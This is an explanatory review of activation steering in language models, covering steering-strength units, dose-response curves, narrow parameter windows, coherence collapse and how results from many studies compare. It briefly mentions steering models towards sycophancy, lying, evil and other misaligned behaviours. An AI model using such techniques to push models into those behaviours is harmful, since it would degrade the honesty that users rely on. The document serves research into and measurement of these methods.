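# Narrow parameter windows and dose-response evidence in activation steering

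## Steering strength, layers and the problem of narrow windows

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model processes a text, an experimenter adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state and observes the effect on the output. A vector for joy should make the text more joyful, and a vector for refusal should make the model turn down more requests. Researchers use the technique both to control models and to study them. If adding a vector changes a behaviour, the part of the internal state that the vector alters has some causal influence on that behaviour.

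In a steering experiment, researchers must choose the layer at which to add the vector and how strongly to apply it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a common problem with choosing the strength. If it is too low, the intended behaviour does not appear, and if it is too high, the model's performance breaks down. Some published effects appear only in a narrow range between the two. For example, a model might show the behaviour at strengths 2 and 4 at one layer, but not at strength 1 or 16. It is hard to know whether such a result is a real effect or an artefact of the chosen settings.

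### The residual stream, layers and logits

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered open models typical of the smaller kind. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers.

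Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* describes this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel shared by all the layers. Steering can work because a vector that the experimenter adds at layer 12 travels through the same channel to the end of the model, and each later layer reads it.

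After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model samples its next token. Logits change smoothly as the stream changes, but a sampled answer either contains the word "yes" or does not. The choice of readout, the quantity the experimenter scores, therefore affects where an effect seems to begin.

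### Extracting a vector and adding it

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. The experimenter runs the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, records the residual stream at one layer, averages within each group and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

What the two groups share cancels out, but every difference between them stays in, including unintended ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, demonstrated the problem by deliberately skewing the data so that roughly 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A simple mean-based vector then pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%.

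The groups do not have to be large. Raj built each vector from 204 to 900 pairs of opposed answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for a single word by asking the model to talk about that word and subtracting its average activations for other words.

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses which tokens to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position of the prompt, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) steers only the last prompt token, so two experiments with the same α can disturb the model by quite different amounts. The operating point is the layer and strength at which a paper reports its result.

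### Why "strength 4" needs a unit

Since α multiplies v, the size of the push depends on the length of v, and researchers do not agree on how long v should be. (Length here means the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

Some papers scale v to length 1 before adding it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this with a vector from layer 40, so α is the length of the push in the model's raw units. Others leave v as the subtraction produced it. *Steering Awareness* does this deliberately, so that α = 1 moves the stream by exactly the difference between the two averages. A third group scales the push to the size of the existing activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give every strength relative to the average norm of the residual stream at the layer in question, so 0.5 means a push half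 as long as a typical activation. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own norm instead, so tokens with smaller activations get smaller pushes.

Suppose that at layer 20 of some model, the residual stream has a typical norm of 80 and the extracted vector has a norm of 10.

| Convention | Length of the push at "strength 4" | Share of the typical norm | Setting that gives a push of length 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
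| Unit-length vector | 4 | 5% | 40 |
| Multiple of the extracted vector | 40 | 50% | 4 |
| Fraction of the typical norm | 320 | 400% | 0.5 |

"Strength 4" can mean a push of 5%, 50% or 400% of the activation's length, depending on the convention, which is an eightyfold range. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, these pushes turn the activation by about 3, 27 and 76 degrees. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are roughly at right angles. Someone who tries to reproduce a narrow effect at "strength 4" under the wrong convention will miss the window and may conclude that the effect doesn't exist.

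Raj gives the general conversion to the last of these units:

η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the vector before α multiplies it and r is the typical norm of the residual stream. In the example, 4 × 10 / 80 = 0.5. Raj reports η next to the raw coefficient because r changes with depth and from model to model. That has an awkward consequence for experiments that compare layers. If the typical norm is 80 at layer 20 and 160 at layer 28, a push of length 40 is half the activation at one layer and a quarter of it at the other. A sweep over layers at fixed raw length is also, without anyone having planned it, a sweep over dose.

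Steering strengths can be hard to compare even between papers from a single company. Lindsey and Sofroniew and colleagues both worked at Anthropic on its Claude models. Lindsey's best strengths were 2 and 4, apparently multiples of the concept vector, since the paper matches a random vector in norm to "a concept vector injected at steering strength 8". These strengths are four to eight times the 0.5 of Sofroniew and colleagues, but the steering vector Lindsey added could just as well have been smaller, because its size also depends on norms that the strengths alone do not give.

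The relative unit is the best of the three for comparison, but the same value can still have different effects in different models. *The Geometry of Yes* scales its vector by the residual norm in two models and steers both at about the same relative depth. The sweep for Qwen 2.5-32B runs from −0.5 to +0.5, while the main sweep for Gemma 3 27B stops at ±0.2, the limit of what the post calls the stable region.

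### The vocabulary of dose-response curves

Steering researchers have borrowed some terms from pharmacology. The dose is the size of the added vector, stated with its unit, and a dose-response curve plots the measured effect against it. In the simplest case the effect stays near its unsteered level at small doses, begins to rise at a threshold, climbs, and levels off at a plateau. The midpoint, or EC50, is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches half of its maximal effect. A common formula for such a curve is the four-parameter logistic:

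E(x) = E₀ + (E_max − E₀) / (1 + (m/x)^k)

E₀ is the response without steering, E_max the plateau, m the midpoint (not Raj's m) and k the steepness. Steepness matters for narrow windows because it determines how much the dose must increase to raise the effect from a tenth of its range to nine tenths. This takes a ninefold increase with k = 2 but only a 1.7-fold increase with k = 8, which looks like a switch on a coarse grid of strengths.

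The threshold is the hardest of these terms to define because it depends on how sensitive the measurement is. An effect with a true rate of 2% will not appear at all in more than a third of experiments with 50 trials. Similarly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of a concept's tokens can change while those tokens are still too rare to appear in the generated text, so a count of sampled answers would miss the change.

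Steering doses are easier to compare as ratios than as absolute differences. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured full dose-response curves for six models, both in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. The highest doses ranged from 13 for one model to 4,096 for another. The midpoint, the dose at which a model reached half its effect, fell by 886 units between chat and agent for Gemma-3-12B and by 12 for one of the Qwen2.5-7B curves. In both cases, the agent midpoint was about 62 or 63% of the chat midpoint. For a given vector and layer, changing the unit multiplies every dose by a constant. This changes the position of a window but not its width, if width is measured as the ratio of the upper edge to the lower one.

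Some dose-response curves rise and then fall, forming an inverted U. In Pinto's data, the response of OLMo-2-7B as an agent climbs to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and falls back to roughly zero by 43. A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so the midpoint of one fitted to such data has no clear meaning.

Much of the decline at high steering strengths has to do with a loss of coherence, meaning that the output is no longer readable text that answers the prompt. The scoring method can also contribute. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the response is free of garbled text, among other conditions. Any score with that condition must fall to zero once the text breaks down, whatever mechanism produced the effect, so the upper edge of such a window depends partly on how success is scored.

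A narrow window is a small range of strengths or layers in which an effect appears, with no effect below it and incoherence above it. Part of the apparent narrowness can come from the grid of strengths tested. If an experimenter tries strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and finds the effect only at 2 and 4, the window is at least a factor of two wide, but it might be nearly a factor of eight.

The standard control is a matched-norm random vector, a random direction scaled to the same length as the steering vector. If any push of that size produced the effect, the random vector would produce it too. At each of 109 operating points, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random ones of equal length. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, and the random ones by almost nothing. In Lindsey's experiments, however, random vectors did trigger reports of an injected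 thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a larger norm. Passing the test shows that the direction matters but not what it represents, so a vector contaminated with a topic, like the one Xenos and colleagues built, could also pass.

### Two readings of the same window

In concept injection, the experimenter steers a model with the vector for a known concept and asks it to report on its internal state. One kind of result is that, at one layer and a couple of strengths, the model reports an injected thought and names the concept in a fraction of the trials. Weaker steering produces no such report, and stronger steering produces garbled text.

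On one interpretation, the model has a real mechanism that responds to the vector, but we can observe it only within a narrow window of steering strengths. Below the window the signal is too weak to change the answer, and above it the mechanism may well still be running, but the model can no longer write a coherent sentence about it. On this view, the window's narrowness is not evidence against the effect.

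The other reading is that something else happened to look like the claimed process within the window. One possibility is luck. A search over 20 layers and 8 strengths tries 160 operating points. If 2% of trials succeed by chance at every point, and each point gets 50 trials, the best point will typically show four or five successes, an apparent rate of 8 to 10% with no effect behind it. The effect could also be real but misidentified. Suppose the vector only makes the model more inclined to say yes. At some strength, the model says yes and mentions the concept often enough to satisfy a judge, while its text is still coherent. In both cases the result is a tuned artefact, meaning that it exists only because of how someone chose the settings or the scoring.

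These accounts predict different results outside the window. If the effect reflects a real process, the logits should usually start to move at doses too small to change the sampled answers, and neighbouring strengths and layers should show weaker versions of the effect. At strengths somewhat above the window, where the full response is already unusable, a measurement taken before the text degrades, such as the logit of the answer's first word, might still show the effect. The window should also be in roughly the same place for new prompts and concepts once the doses are in a common unit.

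If the best result is due to luck, neighbouring settings should score at the baseline, and on fresh data the peak should shrink or appear at a different setting. A general bias towards saying yes is harder to detect because, like a real effect, it should grow smoothly with dose, spread to neighbouring layers and reappear on new prompts. However, it should also produce extra yeses on questions unrelated to injected thoughts where the correct answer is no.

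A real mechanism could also respond so steeply to steering strength that it has no effect just below a threshold and its full effect just above it. On a grid that doubles the strength at each step, this would be hard to distinguish from a chance result at a single setting.

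## How the response to steering strength rises, peaks and collapses

Whether a steep response is plausible depends on how steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. For a model simple enough to solve exactly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how three quantities vary with steering strength: the probability of a single token, the probability of a whole concept, and the damage to the model's predictions. All three curves are smooth, but smooth curves can still produce an effect that appears at only a few strengths.

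### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers and no attention. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector h, which training can place anywhere, and a single matrix W turns that vector into logits. In the training data, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after contexts from its own concept than after any others. For example, if lower-case and upper-case letters are two concepts, a lower-case letter is more likely to follow "aab" than "ABB". Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

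They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words. In exchange, the effect of steering becomes exactly calculable. Adding αv to h changes each token's logit by α times a fixed number, up to a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax ignores. That number is the token's log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − average of log p(z) over contexts without it

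The contexts here are the ones that the experimenter used to build the steering vector. If a token is typically 7.4 times as likely in the contexts with the concept, its M is 2, because e² ≈ 7.4. After steering, the probability of token z is

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and then rescales all of them so that they add up to 1.

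### A word can peak while its concept keeps rising

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards joy, and the model is choosing between "ecstatic", "happy" and "fine" to complete "I feel". Only the first two words express joy.

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "fine" (M = 0) | "ecstatic" or "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
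| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" more than triples and then falls below where it started, although the model is becoming more joyful throughout. The reason is visible in the slope of the curve:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − average M)

The average is over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising and eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. In the example, the average reaches 1 at α ≈ 2.25, which is where the probability of "happy" peaks.

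Theorem 3.3 of the paper gives the general result that each token's probability has a single peak as steering strength increases, except that tokens with the highest M always rise and those with the lowest always fall. Tokens that belong to the target concept also peak at higher strengths than tokens that don't. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this to suggest a "sweet spot" where the concept's tokens are already favoured but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them.

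The theorem implies that a narrow window can appear even when no mechanism has switched off. An experimenter who measures only the probability of "happy" would find an effect around α = 2 that is gone by α = 5, because the probability has shifted to a synonym that the experimenter isn't measuring.

The peak also depends on the prompt. On a new prompt where both joyful words are ten times less likely before steering (0.001 and 0.009), "happy" peaks at a strength of about 3.45 instead of 2.25. At α = 2.25, the two joyful words have a combined probability of 66% on the original prompt but only 15% on the new one. With the same vector and model, one fixed strength can therefore be enough for some prompts and too little for others.

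The concept as a whole behaves more simply. If F is the total probability of its tokens, then

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

where r is the value without steering. The term ν starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If that difference were constant, F would follow an exact logistic curve, the S-shape of a standard dose-response curve. In the example the difference grows from 1.1 towards 2 as "ecstatic" displaces "happy", so the curve is a slightly distorted S. It passes one half at α ≈ 1.79.

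Theorem 3.6 states this result, with the S-shape written as a hyperbolic tangent. For the target concept, F always increases with α. The probability of a competing concept falls to zero in the limit if none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M. This follows from the formula and the proof, although the paper's commentary describes the probability as returning to its unsteered value. As Pinto points out, the theorem describes the curve for one context and doesn't compare contexts. It gives a reason to expect an S-shape on a new prompt, but doesn't predict where the S will sit.

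### What steering costs

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. A higher value means worse predictions. Theorem 3.8 says that for small α, cross-entropy rises in proportion to α²:

increase ≈ ½ · (variance of M) · α²

The variance is taken over the model's own next-token probabilities and averaged over contexts. There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero.

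The benefit of steering, by contrast, has a linear term. Near zero, doubling the strength doubles the gain in concept probability but quadruples the damage, so weak steering does little damage relative to its benefit. In the joy example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of the joyful words from 10% to 11% and increases cross-entropy by about 0.0006. This scaling holds only near zero. At α = 3, the quadratic formula predicts a cross-entropy increase of 0.53, while the true increase in the example is 1.58.

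In the simplified model, the damage would go on growing forever. Real transformers put a limit on it because they rescale (normalise) the residual stream before each layer reads it, as well as before the final logits. As α grows, the added vector makes up more and more of the total. After rescaling, almost nothing remains of the original activation. Proposition 4.1 gives the limit as

logits → LN(v)·Wᵀ

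where LN is the normalisation and W is now the matrix that produces the transformer's logits. The prompt does not appear in this expression. With strong enough steering, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote, and cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

If the added steering vector is at right angles to the activation and η times as long, the original activation contributes 1/√(1 + η²) of the length after rescaling. By this estimate, the share of the prompt that remains at the steered layer is 89% at η = 0.5, 71% at η = 1 and 24% at η = 4.

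The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* tested changes in a steered activation's angle and length separately. It found that the angle carries most of the information about a concept, but that the length also plays an important role. One reason to expect length to matter is that later layers add updates of limited size to the residual stream, so the longer the activation already is, the less those updates can turn it.

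### Tests on eleven models

The eleven test models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and the twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The prediction about single tokens held up well across models and concepts, with most of the tracked tokens rising in probability to a peak and then falling, while a few kept rising. With steering towards joy, the most likely tokens at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". This value of α applies to vectors that are raw differences of means, whereas the plots for vectors of length 1 run to α = 2,000. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. These were the tokens with the most extreme log-odds when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the final layer, where a transformer most resembles the simplified model, but generally not when they steered a middle layer.

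Cross-entropy also behaved as predicted. Measured on a million tokens of web text, it followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is more mixed. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The main text calls the result mostly sigmoidal, while the appendix says the prediction held more often than not. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave messier results than joy. At some layers, the most likely next token over a range of strengths was a dash or a full stop, and the model produced degenerate text without the concept.

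When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve departed from the usual pattern by rising early, dipping, and then rising again. The early rise came from the judge, which had labelled outputs with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of related concepts that should not count, removed most of it. Someone who had tested only low strengths with the first prompt could have reported the early rise as a narrow window.

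The judge's instructions are also the reason these curves level off at high strengths instead of falling. The judge was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. Under a rule like Lindsey's, the same outputs could have produced a window instead of a plateau.

### Why nothing seems to happen at low strengths

In the theory, probabilities begin to change as soon as α leaves zero. The text often does not. If the model always outputs its likeliest token, the answer stays exactly the same until another token overtakes the current favourite. Let L₀ be the margin between them, meaning the difference in their logits without steering. If each unit of steering closes the margin by g, what remains at strength α is L₀ − gα, and the answer changes at

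α* = L₀ / g

In the joy example, the log-probability of "fine" exceeds that of "ecstatic" by log(0.90/0.01) ≈ 4.5, and g, the difference between their values of M, is 2. The two words therefore become equally probable at α* = 4.5/2 = 2.25. Just below that strength, the model still answers "fine" every time, although the two joyful words together have 66% of the probability. "Happy" is not the most probable word at any strength.

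Random sampling softens this edge by an amount that depends on the temperature T, the number by which the model divides its logits before the softmax. If the only options are "fine" and "ecstatic", the share of "ecstatic" rises from 10% to 90% over a range of steering strengths 4.4·T/g wide. At T = 1, that range runs from 1.15 to 3.35, almost a factor of three. At T = 0.2, with nothing changed inside the model, it runs from 2.03 to 2.47, which could easily fall between two points of a grid.

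The response changes even more steeply with steering strength when the behaviour is longer. Suppose an answer counts only if the model makes five independent choices in the right direction, each with the same probability. Raising that probability from 50% to 90% raises the chance of getting the whole answer from 3% to 59%.

The margin does not have to shrink in a straight line. If the steering vector has no direct influence on the two logits and works only through its interaction with later layers, the linear term can vanish. With a purely quadratic response of curvature β, the remaining margin is L₀ − ½|β|α², and the crossing moves to

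α* = √(2L₀ / |β|)

With L₀ = 4.5 and |β| = 1, the answer changes at α = 3. At α = 1, steering has closed only a ninth of the margin, whereas a linear response with the same crossing point would have closed a third. Such a mechanism would be hard to detect below its threshold, even by measuring logits.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's output responds much more to activation changes at some points than at others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's, just after the first layer, and measured how the output changed. The output barely changed within a region, then shifted sharply at a boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. The result may not carry over to steering, because the experiment followed paths between two real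 activations, while a steering vector can lead away from anything the model normally produces. If it does carry over, the flat response at low steering strengths would come from the model itself as well as from the way it picks tokens.

### A control window for single neurons

The most direct attempt to turn these edges into a law is by Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. Forcing the neuron to a chosen value therefore amounts to steering along that direction in most of the models Liu tested. Liu measures the dose in the same relative unit as Raj's η and converts it into

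cos θ = η / √(1 + η²)

Here θ is the angle between the steered activation and the neuron's direction, so cos θ is 0 with no push and near 1 when the push dominates. The formula assumes that the two directions start at right angles, and Liu found that it matched measurements in six models to two decimal places. For an injected vector, this is mostly trigonometry, but it shows that cos θ levels off as η grows. Doubling η from 4 to 8 only raises cos θ from 0.97 to 0.99.

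On this scale, the trigger is the point where a behaviour appears, and the ceiling is the point where the text breaks down. Under the control-window law, a neuron can control the behaviour coherently if and only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition. It is testable only if the trigger and ceiling can be known before the experiment.

The ceiling, the strength at which the text collapses, can be partly predicted. Across five Qwen and Llama models, steering random neurons collapsed the text when the push was on average 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at 0.31 times, and Liu attributes this to a residual stream whose length lies almost entirely in one dimension. Predictions for 15 further neurons missed the ceiling by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu also predicted whether each neuron would have a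 window and was right for 11 of the 15, while guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 10.

Two of the neurons illustrate these windows. One, in Llama-3.1-8B, changes addition into multiplication, so that "3 + 4 =" produces "3 × 4 = 12". The answers can be checked exactly, without a judge model. The model switches from adding to multiplying at a cos θ of about 0.3, and the output starts to degrade at around 0.75 and approaches its ceiling at 0.84. In terms of η, the trigger is about 0.31 and the ceiling about 1.5, a factor of five apart. The other neuron, in Qwen3-4B, makes the model answer English questions in Chinese, with a trigger of 0.30 to 0.32 and the same ceiling. For each neuron, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for how strongly they could push, and none produced the behaviour at any dose.

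The lower edge depended on how much text Liu read. Near the threshold, the language neuron took 96 tokens to switch the model to Chinese at a cos θ of 0.20, but only one token at 0.28. Scoring only the first token therefore puts the threshold about 40% higher than reading a paragraph does. For the arithmetic neuron, the switch took at least eight tokens, and larger doses did not make it faster. No prompt switched within six tokens at any of the thirteen doses tested, so a first-token readout would have missed the effect.

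Liu tried to predict the trigger with the quadratic formula above but rejected it because it overestimated the trigger for every neuron audited, often putting cos θ above 1, which is impossible. Much of the error came from fitting positive and negative doses together. A purely quadratic response would be the same in both directions, but the arithmetic and language neurons produced their effects at doses of only one sign. Extrapolating from the flat start of an S-shaped curve, which shows little sign of the steep part that follows, added to the error.

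After Liu fitted an S-shaped curve to the effective sign alone, the language neuron's first-token margin crossed zero at 0.25 to 0.26, reasonably near the measured trigger of 0.30. The arithmetic neuron's first-token margin never crossed zero. When Liu compared the probabilities of the complete answers instead, the product started 3.5 log units behind the sum and came no closer than 0.4, although in free generation the model was already multiplying at a cos θ of about 0.3. (Products also tend to have more digits than sums, which distorts this comparison.) Some of the effect develops only as the model reads its own steered output. The triggers in the paper are therefore measured values, and the law cannot be used to predict where a window will begin.

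These results make early movement in the logits a less reliable test for a real mechanism, because the experimenter has to pick the right logits and the movement at small doses may be too slight to be useful. Liu could not distinguish the controlling neurons from others at the same depth by their responses to small doses.

### Two smooth curves can make one narrow window

When a success requires both the effect and coherent text, the success rate depends on one curve that rises with strength and another that falls. Suppose that both are logistic, with a scale of 0.4, and that the two conditions are independent at any given strength:

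success(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−(α − 3)/0.4)) × 1/(1 + e^((α − c)/0.4))

The effect reaches one half at α = 3, and coherence falls to one half at α = c.

| α | Effect | Coherence, c = 4 | Success, c = 4 | Success, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
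| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With c = 4, success peaks at 60% and falls to 8% at α = 2 and α = 5. An experimenter who tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would find success rates of about 1%, 8%, 46% and 0%, and might well report that the effect exists only at strength 4. With c = 8, success for the same effect stays above 90% across a broad range of strengths, from about 3.9 to 7.1. If the text broke down earlier, at c = 2, success would never exceed 5%, and a small experiment could miss the effect.

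The effect curve is identical in all three cases, so the width of the window is a poor measure of how strong or sharp the underlying effect is. The width depends mainly on the distance between the two midpoints, and several things can move the coherence midpoint without moving the effect midpoint. A stricter definition of coherence lowers it, and so does requiring a longer answer, which has more places to go wrong. If the steering vector includes an irrelevant direction, that component uses up part of the push the model can tolerate without adding to the effect. The coherence midpoint also varies between models. Gemma's text collapsed at a cos θ of about 0.30 in Liu's experiments, so an effect with the same trigger point as the arithmetic neuron's would have almost no window in Gemma.

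*Why Steering Works* (2026) presents a version of this two-curve picture. It separates preference, the tendency towards the target concept, from utility, the ability to produce coherent text that fits the task. Across several control methods, stronger control increased preference and lowered utility. The paper fits a model to its data in which utility declines as steering pushes activations away from the region where the language model's activations normally lie. The same decay also reduces preference, so the effect may weaken at high strengths even under a score that ignores coherence. The fitted curves matched the measurements well in the settings tested, but this supports the shape of the curves more than the explanation, since other causes of declining utility could produce a similar shape.

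The weakest assumption in multiplying the two rates is that effect and coherence are independent. The responses with the strongest effect may also be the most likely to become incoherent. At α = 3.5 with c = 4, where both rates are 78%, the share of responses that both show the effect and stay coherent could be anywhere from 55% to 78%, depending on how much the failures overlap. To find the actual share, an experimenter has to score effect and coherence separately on the same responses.

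## How wide the usable range of strengths is in published sweeps

Ordinary behavioural steering aims to change the topic, tone or values of a model's answers. Its usable range lies between the strength where the effect appears and the strength where the text breaks down, and the width of this range differs greatly between published sweeps. The ratio of the highest working strength to the lowest is less than 1.4 in one case and perhaps 4 or more in another. Most of these ratios are only bounds, because few researchers report both ends of the range.

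### A twofold range for the Eiffel Tower

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, scored effect and coherence on the same answers. Louapre wanted to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refer constantly to the Eiffel Tower, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge in Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration of steering on one of its own models. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. Many of these directions, called features, match recognisable concepts.

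Louapre added the Eiffel Tower feature, scaled to length 1, at layer 15 of 32, using strengths from 0 to 14. The model answered 50 prompts at each strength, and a judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Below a strength of 5, the answers looked like those of the unsteered model. Between 5 and 10, the tower score rose while the other two fell abruptly, with the threshold at about 7 to 9. At higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings of "E E E E". The best compromise was 8.5, a little over half the typical activation norm of about 15.

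Even if every strength from 5 to 10 counts as working, the range is only a factor of two. The best strength also worked less well than its average scores suggest. On a larger set of 400 prompts, those averages were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre also combined each answer's three scores into a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any score is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. The harmonic mean averaged 0.44, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. Telling the model to mention the tower, without steering, gave an average harmonic mean of 1.67.

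*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model's prose between calm and stormy, using Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon* as the test case. The search covered 28 layers and 8 strengths, from 5% to 50% of each layer's mean norm. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence also fell there. Of the 224 combinations of layer and strength, 8 made the final selection. The model moved easily from calm to storm but much less easily back.

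### Behaviours and directions

Bas and Novak (2025) cover the widest range of behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, sycophancy and impersonating Marie Curie, using coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

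Trait expression rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. The decline in trait expression is more likely due to the text breaking down, since the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no such peak for a whole concept.

A minority of the behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering. For the others, the paper gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In the description of the sweep, personas and style cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak lower and decline earlier. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 under steering, misaligned behaviours 71.3 and personas only 67.1. Public figures do worst in both accounts. The usable range clearly depends on the behaviour, but the study doesn't establish which kinds have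 the widest range.

Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples behind a vector predicts better steering. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and average trait score was −0.045. With so few data points, the true correlation could lie between about −0.32 and 0.24, so a strong link is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Average scores can also miss differences in the doses at which vectors work, since a vector that takes effect and breaks the text at lower doses could have the same average as one that does both at higher doses.

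*Look Before You Steer* (2026) claims in its subtitle that geometry predicts the steerability of sparse-autoencoder features, but it measured only the lower edge of the usable range. For each feature, it recorded the smallest coefficient between 0.25 and 20 that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. Its claim and Bas and Novak's null result could both be right, because something that predicts where the effect begins doesn't necessarily predict the average score.

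Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to compute the steering vector for one persona, a vegan. With little data, the trait score peaked at low coefficients. With more data, it kept improving as the coefficient rose. They concluded that larger datasets allow more aggressive steering. But the difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as they added examples. Unless they rescaled the vectors, the same coefficient then changed the activations less, so part of the wider coefficient range may only reflect a shorter vector.

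The usable range of strengths can differ even between the two directions of one scale. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered models towards one of two opposed values, such as self-direction or security, over ten turns of conversation with a second model playing the user. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on activations, tracked which value the conversation leaned towards. A judge model scored coherence from 0 to 100, where 65 or more means generally coherent. The coherence scores below are for plain difference-of-means steering, with the user pushing in the same direction as the steering.

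| Model and target value | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-direction | 92.4 | 91.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, security | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, universalism | 87.6 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, power | 92.9 | 84.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, universalism | 91.2 | 68.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, universalism | 86.0 | not tested | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, power | 61.1 | not tested | 26.0 |

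For both Llama models, α = 4 was the smallest strength with a clear effect on the probe. If that holds for steering towards security in the 8B model, the effect begins between 3 and 4, the same interval in which coherence collapses. In that case, the largest usable strength is less than 1.33 times the smallest. Raising α to 5 moved the probe score only from −0.33 to −0.35. When steering towards self-direction, by contrast, the text was still generally coherent at the highest strength tested.

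The value in a pair that makes a model lose coherence first varies by model. The Llama models lost coherence first when steered towards universalism, and Qwen when steered towards power.

### The same recipe in different models

*Same recipe, different curves*, a personal blog post by the independent researcher bamdad, compares models directly by extracting vectors for formality, sentiment and verbosity from each in the same way. The post sets the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. It measures formality with a word-based score, and coherence by repetition and by how improbable the text is under the unsteered model.

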